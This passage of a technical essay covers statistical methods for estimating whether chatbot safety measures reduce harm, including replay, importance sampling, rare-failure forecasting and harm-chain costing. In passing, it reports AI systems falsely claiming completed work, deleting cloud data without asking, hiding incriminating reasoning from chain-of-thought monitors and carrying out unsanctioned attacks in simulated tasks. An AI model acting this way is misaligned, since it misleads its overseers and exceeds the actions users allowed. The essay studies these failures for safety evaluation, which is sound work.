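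This matters for any claim that a safety measure will keep preventing harm. The next round of training can undo an improvement from training, whereas a filter stays in place until someone removes it. The earlier calculations of how much growth a 65% cut can offset hold only if the cut lasts. A company could check this by replaying the same conversations through every new release and using the same grader each time. As people's use of the product changes, it would also need new conversations to show whether the gain still applies.

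### Switching a safety measure on and off

OpenAI's study compares models rather than safety measures, but a company can use the same method to evaluate a measure by replaying the opening of each conversation twice with the same model, once with the measure and once without. OpenAI came close to this in the comparison of its older refusal training with its newer training, described earlier, when it gave past ChatGPT prompts to versions of a model that differed only in that training.

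With a paired replay, openings that produce harm both times or neither time cancel out:

**effect per response = (harmful only with the measure − harmful only without it) / number of openings**

The result is negative if the measure reduces harm. Pairing can also reduce the data needed. A live trial needed about 392,000 conversations per group to distinguish a rate of 30 per 100,000 from a rate of 20. If the invented measure prevents 10 harmful responses per 100,000 and causes none, a paired replay can detect the difference with about 78,000 openings. If it prevents 15 and causes 5, the replay needs about 157,000.

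These savings depend on failures recurring on the same openings. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer an opening dangerously once and safely the next time. If failures were almost entirely random, pairing would save nothing and the company would again need about 392,000 openings. A filter that only blocks finished responses is the easiest to test, because the company can generate one response and check whether the filter would have stopped it.

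Randomness also makes it hard to identify the harm that a measure causes. A response that is harmful only with the measure may result from the measure or from chance. The company can check by generating many responses to the same opening with and without the measure. It should exclude the original pair from the count, because it chose the opening for that pair's bad result, and including the pair would overstate the harm. Done this way, replay can come closer than a live trial to distinguishing a measure that prevents 10 harmful responses from one that prevents 15 and causes 5.

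A paired replay estimates the measure's effect per response on a fixed set of openings. It leaves out induced and displaced use, and it can't show how people would have replied to a refusal. It also applies the measure only to the last response, so a company might replay a conversation up to its tenth message even though the measure would have stopped it at the second.

One alternative is to simulate the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers who respond to what the agent says. The bank runs the current agent and each candidate under the same simulator settings, then sends promising candidates to a live trial. Scores from simulated and real conversations were highly correlated across four released versions, though four is a very small sample. Nubank also tested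 other models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the model it chose raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points.

That outcome measures service rather than safety, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. Still, Alcobaça and colleagues sensibly use simulation first, to find differences large enough to be worth testing, and leave small or unclear ones to the live trial. With real openings, nobody has to invent what customers want, so a company might well use them alongside simulation.

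### Reweighting old conversations to a new mix

The effect measured in a paired replay depends on which conversations the company replays. In the invented example, the measure lowers the new model's rate from 50 to 30 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations on the first quarter's conversations, and from 30 to 20 on the second quarter's. Applying the first result to the second quarter's 300 million conversations would give an estimate of 60,000 harmful responses averted instead of 30,000.

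If the company knows the new mix, it can correct for this by giving each old conversation a weight:

**weight = category's share of new use / category's share of old use**

**reweighted rate = sum of the weights of harmful responses / number of openings**

Sensitive conversations fell from 10% to 5% of use, so each one gets a weight of 0.5. Ordinary ones rose from 90% to 95%, so each gets a weight of about 1.06. Reweighting the first quarter's replay this way gives rates of 30 without the measure and 20 with it. These match the second quarter's rates exactly because the example assumes that the rates within each category stayed the same.

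Léon Bottou and colleagues described a more general form of this method in 2013, using search ad placement as their example. They reweighted logged traffic to estimate what would have happened if the system had made different choices. This needs no replay, but the system must have made its original choices partly at random, with known probabilities.

Suppose a company sends a random 20% of borderline responses to a human reviewer and wants to know what would happen at 50%. Reviewed cases get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average of the recorded harm estimates the harm rate at 50% review. Unlike replay, this estimate reflects what users actually did next. But it is reliable only if reviewers would be equally careful with 2.5 times as many cases.

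Reweighting becomes unreliable when the old data contain too few examples of what matters in the new data. Suppose conversations about a new health feature will be 5% of future use but were only 0.1% of past use, so each past one gets a weight of 50. In a sample of 100,000 openings, only 100 would represent that 5%, and one harmful response among them would add 50 per 100,000 to the estimated rate. If no past conversation involved the feature, there is nothing to reweight. OpenAI similarly warns that its results are not evidence that replay will work after sudden changes in what a model can do.

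Reweighting old conversations by category can also miss changes within a category. If the sensitive conversations in the new period come from people in deeper distress, the old ones won't be representative even with the right total weight. Reweighting also won't account for people who opt out of letting OpenAI use their data, unless they resemble those who don't.

Outsiders face an extreme form of this problem because they have no access to recent logs. OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the average forecast from this data was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from its own recent conversations. Forecasts from the public data were correct about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with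 about 50% for guessing.

Some of OpenAI's graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which outsiders normally can't see. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviours in the WildChat replays rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore spot a large difference between two chatbots, but would probably miss a safety measure that cut harm by a third. Reweighting WildChat to match a company's published data on how people use its chatbot might help, though conversations from 2023 include hardly any of the agent tasks people now give these systems.

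### Forecasts and outcomes since July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) compares replays of past GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so that flaws in the test environment would affect both models. The comparison removes any error that changes both models' rates by the same factor. It doesn't remove errors from a flaw that affects one model more, such as a badly simulated browser that only the new model tends to misuse.

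The replays predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content for the two models. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among misaligned behaviours, false claims to have completed work fell by about 30% and cases of hidden uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing about 20 behaviours. Up to two significant results would be expected by chance, so some of these four changes may not be real.

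The test environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through the model, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the error for disallowed content, but not all of the error for misaligned behaviour.

Outcomes are harder to find than forecasts. OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but by July it had changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the actual rates. A major advantage of the method is that anyone can check its forecasts later. A company that keeps improving its software loses this advantage unless it also keeps the old version running until it has the results.

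Rates from different reports can't substitute for the missing data. GPT-5.4's real rate of harassment was 63.4 per 100,000, while the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. For mental health, the rate rose from 5.2 for GPT-5.4 to a forecast of about 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may have changed, but shifts this large in opposite directions suggest that OpenAI also changed its graders or its definitions.

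The July card includes one comparison with real use. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the old model, which is the closest it has come to a paired replay. GPT-5.6 Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting from the old model's tasks alone.

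In August, two other kinds of test gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated ChatGPT models, reports conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke bad responses. Failures on self-harm rose from 3.3% of responses for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments showed no such increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

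Both results could be right. The new model may be worse only in rare, hard conversations. The experiment may also have been too small, since distinguishing a rate of 5 per 100,000 (about GPT-5.2's rate for self-harm) from a rate of 10 per 100,000 takes roughly 470,000 responses in each group. Replaying a large sample of ordinary conversations about self-harm through both models would help decide between these explanations without putting anyone at risk.

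OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the real improvement was smaller than the drop in flags suggests.

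OpenAI says that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Its other alignment tests also favoured Astra. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity tasks far more often than Sol did. Both findings can be true, because everyday coding tasks at OpenAI probably include few situations that would lead a model to attack outside software. A replay can only show how a model behaves in situations like those in its sample, and some of the most serious failures may occur in other situations.

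## Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a replay with the right kinds of conversation may contain too few of them to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the invented assistant gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent in 1 of every 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including even one such case, but the company should expect 30 among the second quarter's 300 million conversations.

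Growth therefore changes which failures a company has to deal with, as well as how many. A product with 10,000 conversations a day would go nearly three years between failures this rare, while the invented assistant has one about every three days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about real chatbots, which are used so much that failures nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

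### How many failures a clean test allows

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

Under the rule of three, if a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a million conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 per million, or about 900 failures in 300 million conversations. A company can't tell from this test whether to expect none, 30 or 900.

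A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 harmful prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such prompts. A test needs about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which has 2,100.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 users with ten each, and anyone who gets the failure once gets it every time. The company then has only 100,000 independent tests, and the bound rises to 9,000 failures. If the conversations are independent but the grader catches only a fifth of the failures, the bound is 4,500.

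Reports of a 0% failure rate often omit the information needed to calculate a bound on the true rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor its rounding rule. A rate that rounds to 0.0% could be almost 0.05%, or about 150,000 failures in 300 million conversations.

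### Zero before and zero after

Suppose the invented company tests a million conversations without its safety measure and a million with it, and finds no severe failures in either set. The true rate of severe failures in each case could be anywhere from zero to 3 per million. Over the quarter, the measure might have prevented as many as 900 severe failures, caused as many as 900, or had no effect.

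*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends cautiously comparing failure rates by dividing the upper bound on the rate with a safeguard by the lower bound on the rate without it. Here the lower bound is zero, so the company can't put an upper limit on how many times more common the safeguard might have made the failure.

A larger trial is rarely practical. By the sample-size formula for side-by-side trials, detecting that a measure halves a failure rate of 1 in 10 million takes about 470 million conversations per group, more than the invented assistant has in the whole quarter. The company needs a way to learn from conversations that almost went wrong, or to make failures more common in its tests while still being able to estimate their real rate.

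### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, take the first approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method uses the randomness in a language model's answers. A model might refuse a question about chlorine gas 9,999 times and answer it once. Asking once will almost certainly produce a refusal, but the query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour on any one try, is 1 in 10,000.

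Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher.
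4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

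In an invented example, the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query is 10⁻⁸ in a sample of 100 and 10⁻⁴ in a sample of 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In a million queries, the company should expect about five failures, nearly all of them from queries more dangerous than any of the 1,000 it tested.

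Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote up to 100,000 queries about each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, and other results for up to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

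| What they forecast | Average error, line through the highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

These averages include some very large errors. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and they were too low in 34% of cases. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because it takes little compute to calculate. When the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. But that experiment extended to at most 10,000 queries and included only failures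 common enough to appear in a few hundred tries.

The method was much more accurate than the bell curve, but its errors are still large compared with the effect of most safety measures. It is also untested at the scale of a popular chatbot. The deployments in the study were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 queries to the invented assistant's 300 million conversations requires extending the line by a factor of 300,000.

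Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even for much smaller extrapolations. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest such probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the "deployment" had only eight times as many prompts as the test.

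They give two main reasons for such errors. The true tail may curve away from the line, or the deployment may contain a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on the missing kind, no forecasting method can correct for the gap. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as, or more than, training directly against that risk.

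### Oversampling risky conversations

With importance sampling, a company tests inputs it suspects are dangerous more often than they occur in real use, so that failures are more common in the test. It then corrects for this by weighting each result by the input's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of the hypothetical assistant's conversations because they mention toxic chemicals. Of the 30 nerve-agent failures expected in the quarter without the measure, 24 are in flagged conversations. The company still runs a million tests, but takes a fifth of them from flagged conversations.

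| Invented importance sample | Flagged | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the quarter | 300,000 | 299.7 million |
| Conversations tested | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Weight | 0.005 | about 1.25 |
| Severe failures found | 16 | 0 |
| Estimate for the quarter | 24 | 0 |
| 95% limits for the quarter | 14 to 39 | at most 1,100 |

The weighted number of failures is 16 × 0.005 = 0.08 per million conversations, or 24 in the quarter. A random sample of the same size would probably have contained no failures.

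Importance sampling gives a precise estimate for conversations where people already expected failures, but the last column shows that it is less precise for the rest. Because the company ran fewer tests on unflagged conversations, its bound for them is 1,100, higher than the 900 that a clean random sample would have given for all conversations. The other six failures are in the unflagged group, and the test found none of them.

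Letting an algorithm look for the dangerous inputs is one way to reduce this dependence on human suspicion. In early work on this at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, Wu and Hilton (2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*) estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token when given random inputs of a specified kind. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

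Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token according to how much that token pushed the model towards the rare output, treating each position separately. The other used a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those that brought the model closer to the rare output, so it could also find combinations of tokens that lead to that output. This second method did better on the larger models, probably because combinations matter more in them.

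The other two methods didn't need to find any failures. One recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. The other fitted a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the winning token's score, and was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

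Importance sampling worked best overall, but the comparison makes all four methods look better than they would in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a company wouldn't have for an unknown failure. The tests also used single tokens and random inputs, which are very different from a chatbot helping someone make a weapon.

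### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole responses. They first showed how much testing each prompt only once can miss. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five safety-trained open models, recorded each model's most likely response, and then sampled 10,000 responses to every prompt.

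| Prompts with at least one harmful response | Most likely response only | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. (The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6% to 99.5%.)

Grading errors may account for part of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of sets of 10,000 harmless responses would contain at least one flagged as harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, a small language model, can make mistakes. But the same grader flagged far fewer prompts for Olmo than for Llama, which suggests that false alarms don't explain the whole increase.

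Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers built a less safe version of each model. They identified the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and partly removed it. They then sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted them:

**estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version]**

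If a harmful response is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the real model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the real model, because otherwise a few responses with huge weights determine the estimate. To keep it close, the researchers blended the two models' predictions or let the unsafe version write only the opening words.

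This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one prompt. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to check estimates this small, and the comparison with brute-force sampling left out prompts for which brute force found no harm.

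Small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rewrite each prompt 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewrite. A company that tests only one wording of each question could therefore miss most of the risk. The researchers also used some of the rewritten prompts to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were good, but the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first.

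The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They keep shifting the sampling towards half-finished responses that seem likely to end in the rare failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability in closed models by breaking it into several larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They tested this method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts. But the prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues describe the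 results as a common standard for comparing models, not estimates of how often something happens in real use. Multiplying them by a company's number of conversations therefore wouldn't reliably estimate how many extreme responses its users would get.

### Comparing tails with and without a measure

A safety measure can halve a chatbot's common failures and leave the rarest ones untouched. Developers train models and build filters using examples of failures they have seen, and the rarest failures may look nothing like those examples. This won't show up in the overall harm rate. In the invented example, the measure cuts the quarter's harmful responses from 90,000 to 60,000. The 30 nerve-agent failures make up at most 0.05% of either total, so the totals would look almost the same whether the measure prevented all of them or none.

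The company should therefore estimate rare failures separately, using the same inputs and the same grader with and without the measure. Suppose it repeats its importance sample with the measure on and finds 4 failures in flagged conversations instead of 16. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1 time in 85. The estimate for the quarter falls by 75%, from 24 failures to 6.

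But if the measure is a filter that looks for the same chemical terms as the classifier, it won't prevent any of the six failures in unflagged conversations. The true total falls from 30 to 12, a cut of 60%. A company that uses the same clues to choose its tests and to block harm will overestimate its success, because its tests also miss the failures that its filter misses. Choosing some of the tests by a different method, such as reports from users, would help.

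Elicitation probabilities allow a more detailed comparison. The next table adds two possible measures to the earlier invented example and shows the chance that the most dangerous query produces a failure on a single try.

| Number of queries (invented) | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
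| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 million | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 |

Measures A and B look equally good in a test of 1,000 queries. Measure A lowers the risk across the whole tail, but once use has grown tenfold, the worst query is as dangerous as it was before the measure. Measure B works well on common queries but less well on rarer ones, and by a million queries it no longer improves the worst case.

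A single small test can show that a measure has moved the tail a long way, but it can't rank two good measures. The company could in principle distinguish A from B by the slope of the line through each one's ten highest scores, but A and B differ by less than a factor of 7 in every row, and the average error in forecasting the highest probability was a factor of 47. Using the same queries for both measures should cancel some of the error. Averaging forecasts from many different test sets also helps. It reduced Jones and colleagues' typical error for the share of dangerous queries from a factor of 6 to about 2.4.

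### Failures that no past conversation contains

The main objection to all these estimates is that the worst failures may come from uses and abilities that don't exist yet. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, but they say that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings. The zero-event bound, importance sampling and replay all depend on the same assumption. Replaying ordinary chats, for example, could not have shown OpenAI how often its agents would attack a company like Hugging Face, because those chats give a model no tools for hacking.

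New abilities can also make an estimate out of date, even when people ask the same questions, because an elicitation probability depends on both the query and the model. If a model lacks the information needed to make a nerve agent, it will fail to give working instructions however often someone asks, but those failures are no evidence about a successor that has the information. A company therefore has to repeat the whole estimate for each new model, with and without the safety measure.

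The objection limits what the estimates cover, but they are still useful. If the invented assistant's users keep having the same kinds of conversation with the same model, then without the measure about 24 nerve-agent failures will continue to occur in flagged conversations each quarter. New uses add to that number, so the estimate is better read as a minimum than as a forecast of all severe failures.

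The company can also test new uses separately as they appear. Suppose 1% of the quarter's conversations, or 3 million, involve a new feature. If the company closely checks the first 10,000 conversations that use it and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 900 failures across all 3 million, provided early users resemble later ones.

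## From fewer bad responses to less harm, and at what cost

Some harmful responses hurt people directly, as hateful ones do, but most do damage only if someone acts on them. A person who gets bad tax advice may check it or forget about it, and a person who follows dangerous instructions might have found the same ones with a search engine. To get from harmful responses to injuries or losses, an analyst can multiply the steps in between, in what is known as a harm chain:

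**harm averted = responses averted × share acted on × share that would not have happened anyway × severity**

The invented company's measure averted 30,000 harmful responses in the second quarter, according to the side-by-side comparison on its new model. Suppose people would have acted on 2% of them, and half of the resulting harmful events would not have happened without the response. The measure then averted 30,000 × 2% × 50% = 300 harmful events. Multiplying by the average severity of an event would give the total harm averted, in injuries or dollars.

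Each share applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. The 50%, for example, covers only people who acted on a response. It could well be higher for users in general, because people who act on dangerous instructions may be determined enough to find them elsewhere.

Averages can also hide where the harm comes from. Suppose 29,000 of the responses are bad tax advice, which people act on 1% of the time, and 1,000 give the wrong dose of a medicine, which people act on 31% of the time. The overall share is still 2% and the total still 300 events, but the 1,000 medical responses account for 155 of them. Averting another 1,000 bad responses would prevent 5 more events if they were about tax and 155 if they were about medicine. Using the 2% average would give 10, which is wrong in both cases. It is therefore better to work through the chain separately for each kind of harm, especially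 as severity also differs.

### What each averted event costs

Suppose the measure wrongly refuses 0.1% of the quarter's 300 million conversations, and each of these 300,000 refusals costs the user $0.50 in lost time, or $150,000 in all. Running the measure costs another $3 million, for a total of $3.15 million, or $10,500 per harmful event averted. On these figures, the measure is worth having if the average event does more than $10,500 of damage. That is probably true of a serious injury, but not of a small tax penalty.

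Each event averted comes with 1,000 wrongful refusals, but these make up only 5% of the cost because the company values each one at $0.50. If it valued them at $10 each, they would cost $3 million in total, and the cost per event averted would rise to $20,000.

A refusal can itself cause harm, for example when the assistant won't warn someone about a dangerous combination of medicines. If one in 1,000 wrongly refused users came to serious harm as a result, that would be 300 new events, and the measure would have no net benefit. The company would notice this only if it could find out what happened to the people it refused.

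The $10,500 leaves out several other costs:

- engineers' time to build the measure
- slower responses for everyone
- distress among staff who review flagged conversations
- the privacy that users lose if the measure involves monitoring

It also leaves out benefits to the company, such as fewer lawsuits. Nurses, security researchers and survivors of abuse bear more of the burden because they have more reason than most people to ask questions that look dangerous.

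The right figure for deciding how strict to make the measure is the cost of averting each additional event, not the average cost. Suppose a stricter setting would avert 30 more events but wrongly refuse 1% of conversations instead of 0.1%. The average cost would rise to about $13,600 per event, which might still seem acceptable. But the extra refusals would cost $1.35 million, or $45,000 for each of the 30 additional events averted.

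### How uncertain the 300 is

Suppose the company is 95% sure that its figure for responses averted is right to within a factor of 1.5, the share acted on to within a factor of 4, and the share that would not have happened anyway to within a factor of 1.6. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 31 events averted, and multiplying the three highest gives 2,880. That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

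A common assumption is that the inputs are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each one follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The uncertainty factor F for the product follows from the factors for the inputs:

**(ln F)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 1.6)²**

This gives an F of about 4.6, so the measure averted 66 to 1,370 events, at a cost of $2,300 to $48,000 each.

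| Input (invented) | Central value | 95% range | Share of the variance | Events averted if the company knew this input exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses averted | 30,000 | 20,000 to 45,000 | 7% | 69 to 1,300 |
| Share acted on | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | 83% | 161 to 558 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 31% to 80% | 10% | 71 to 1,270 |

The share of harmful responses that users act on accounts for 83% of the variance (on the logarithmic scale). Even a perfect trial of the measure would barely narrow the range, because the company already knows fairly well how many harmful responses the measure prevents. The company would learn far more by asking a sample of users what they did after getting a harmful response, though people may not answer honestly.

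The 300 is a median, and the mean is about 405, because the true number is more likely to be far above 300 than equally far below it. A company adding up the expected benefits of many measures should use means. Dividing the cost by the mean gives about $7,800 per event, while dividing by the median gives $10,500, so two analysts with the same beliefs could report quite different costs.

Many published models use a Monte Carlo simulation instead of a formula. A computer draws a value for each input at random from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty. For this simple chain the simulation would reproduce the range of 66 to 1,370, but it also works where the formula doesn't:

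- The measure might do more harm than good, whereas a lognormal quantity can never be negative.
- A share can't exceed 100%, though the lognormal assumption gives the last share about a 1 in 500 chance of doing so.
- The inputs may be related. If the logarithms of the two shares had a correlation of 0.5, F would be 5.6, and with a correlation of −0.5 it would be 3.6.

More draws make the calculation more exact, but they don't make the inputs more accurate.

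### Would it have happened anyway?

Researchers can estimate the third link of the chain with an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI with people who have only the usual tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio as the main result:

**U = performance with AI / performance without AI**

If performance means the share of people who succeed, and the same people would try with or without the AI, then the share of AI-assisted successes that would not have happened without it is 1 − 1/U. The invented assistant's 50% corresponds to a U of 2. If U is 1 or less, the share is zero, and blocking the AI's help does not prevent any harm.

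Conclusions about harm depend heavily on the comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early study that had no comparison group and concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. Researchers at the RAND Corporation then had teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning them either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans made with the model did not score significantly higher.

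Someone with a plan would still have to do difficult laboratory work to produce a working virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

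Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In the harm chain, the share of harm that would not have happened without AI could therefore be between zero and 62%.

The trial is less informative than one would expect from its size because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is roughly the effect we assumed with the invented 50%.

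Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing human cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). That would make the third link about 30%, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low.

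Because the classifiers were off, the trial also gives an upper bound on how much they could have achieved. If unguarded AI raised novices' success by a factor of 1.42, then even a perfect safeguard would have prevented only 30% of the AI group's successes. This bound applies to novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Newer models may help more, and people with some training may benefit more from them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

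A non-significant result does not show that a model is safe by Vaccaro and colleagues' standards. They recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, and planning for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold improvement. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, so their trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold effect on those tasks. A fivefold limit is debatable, since even a doubling would matter a lot for an attack that could kill 100,000 people.

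If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, though, the lack of successes may be due to chance. Some of the studies they review had only 8 or 10 people per group. With a true success rate of 6.6%, a group of ten would have no successes about half the time.

They also recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether people add anything to the model's work. To evaluate a safety measure, researchers would need another group whose AI has the measure switched on. The harm averted would be the difference between the groups using the AI with and without the measure, multiplied by the number of people who would try.

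### Models of misuse risk

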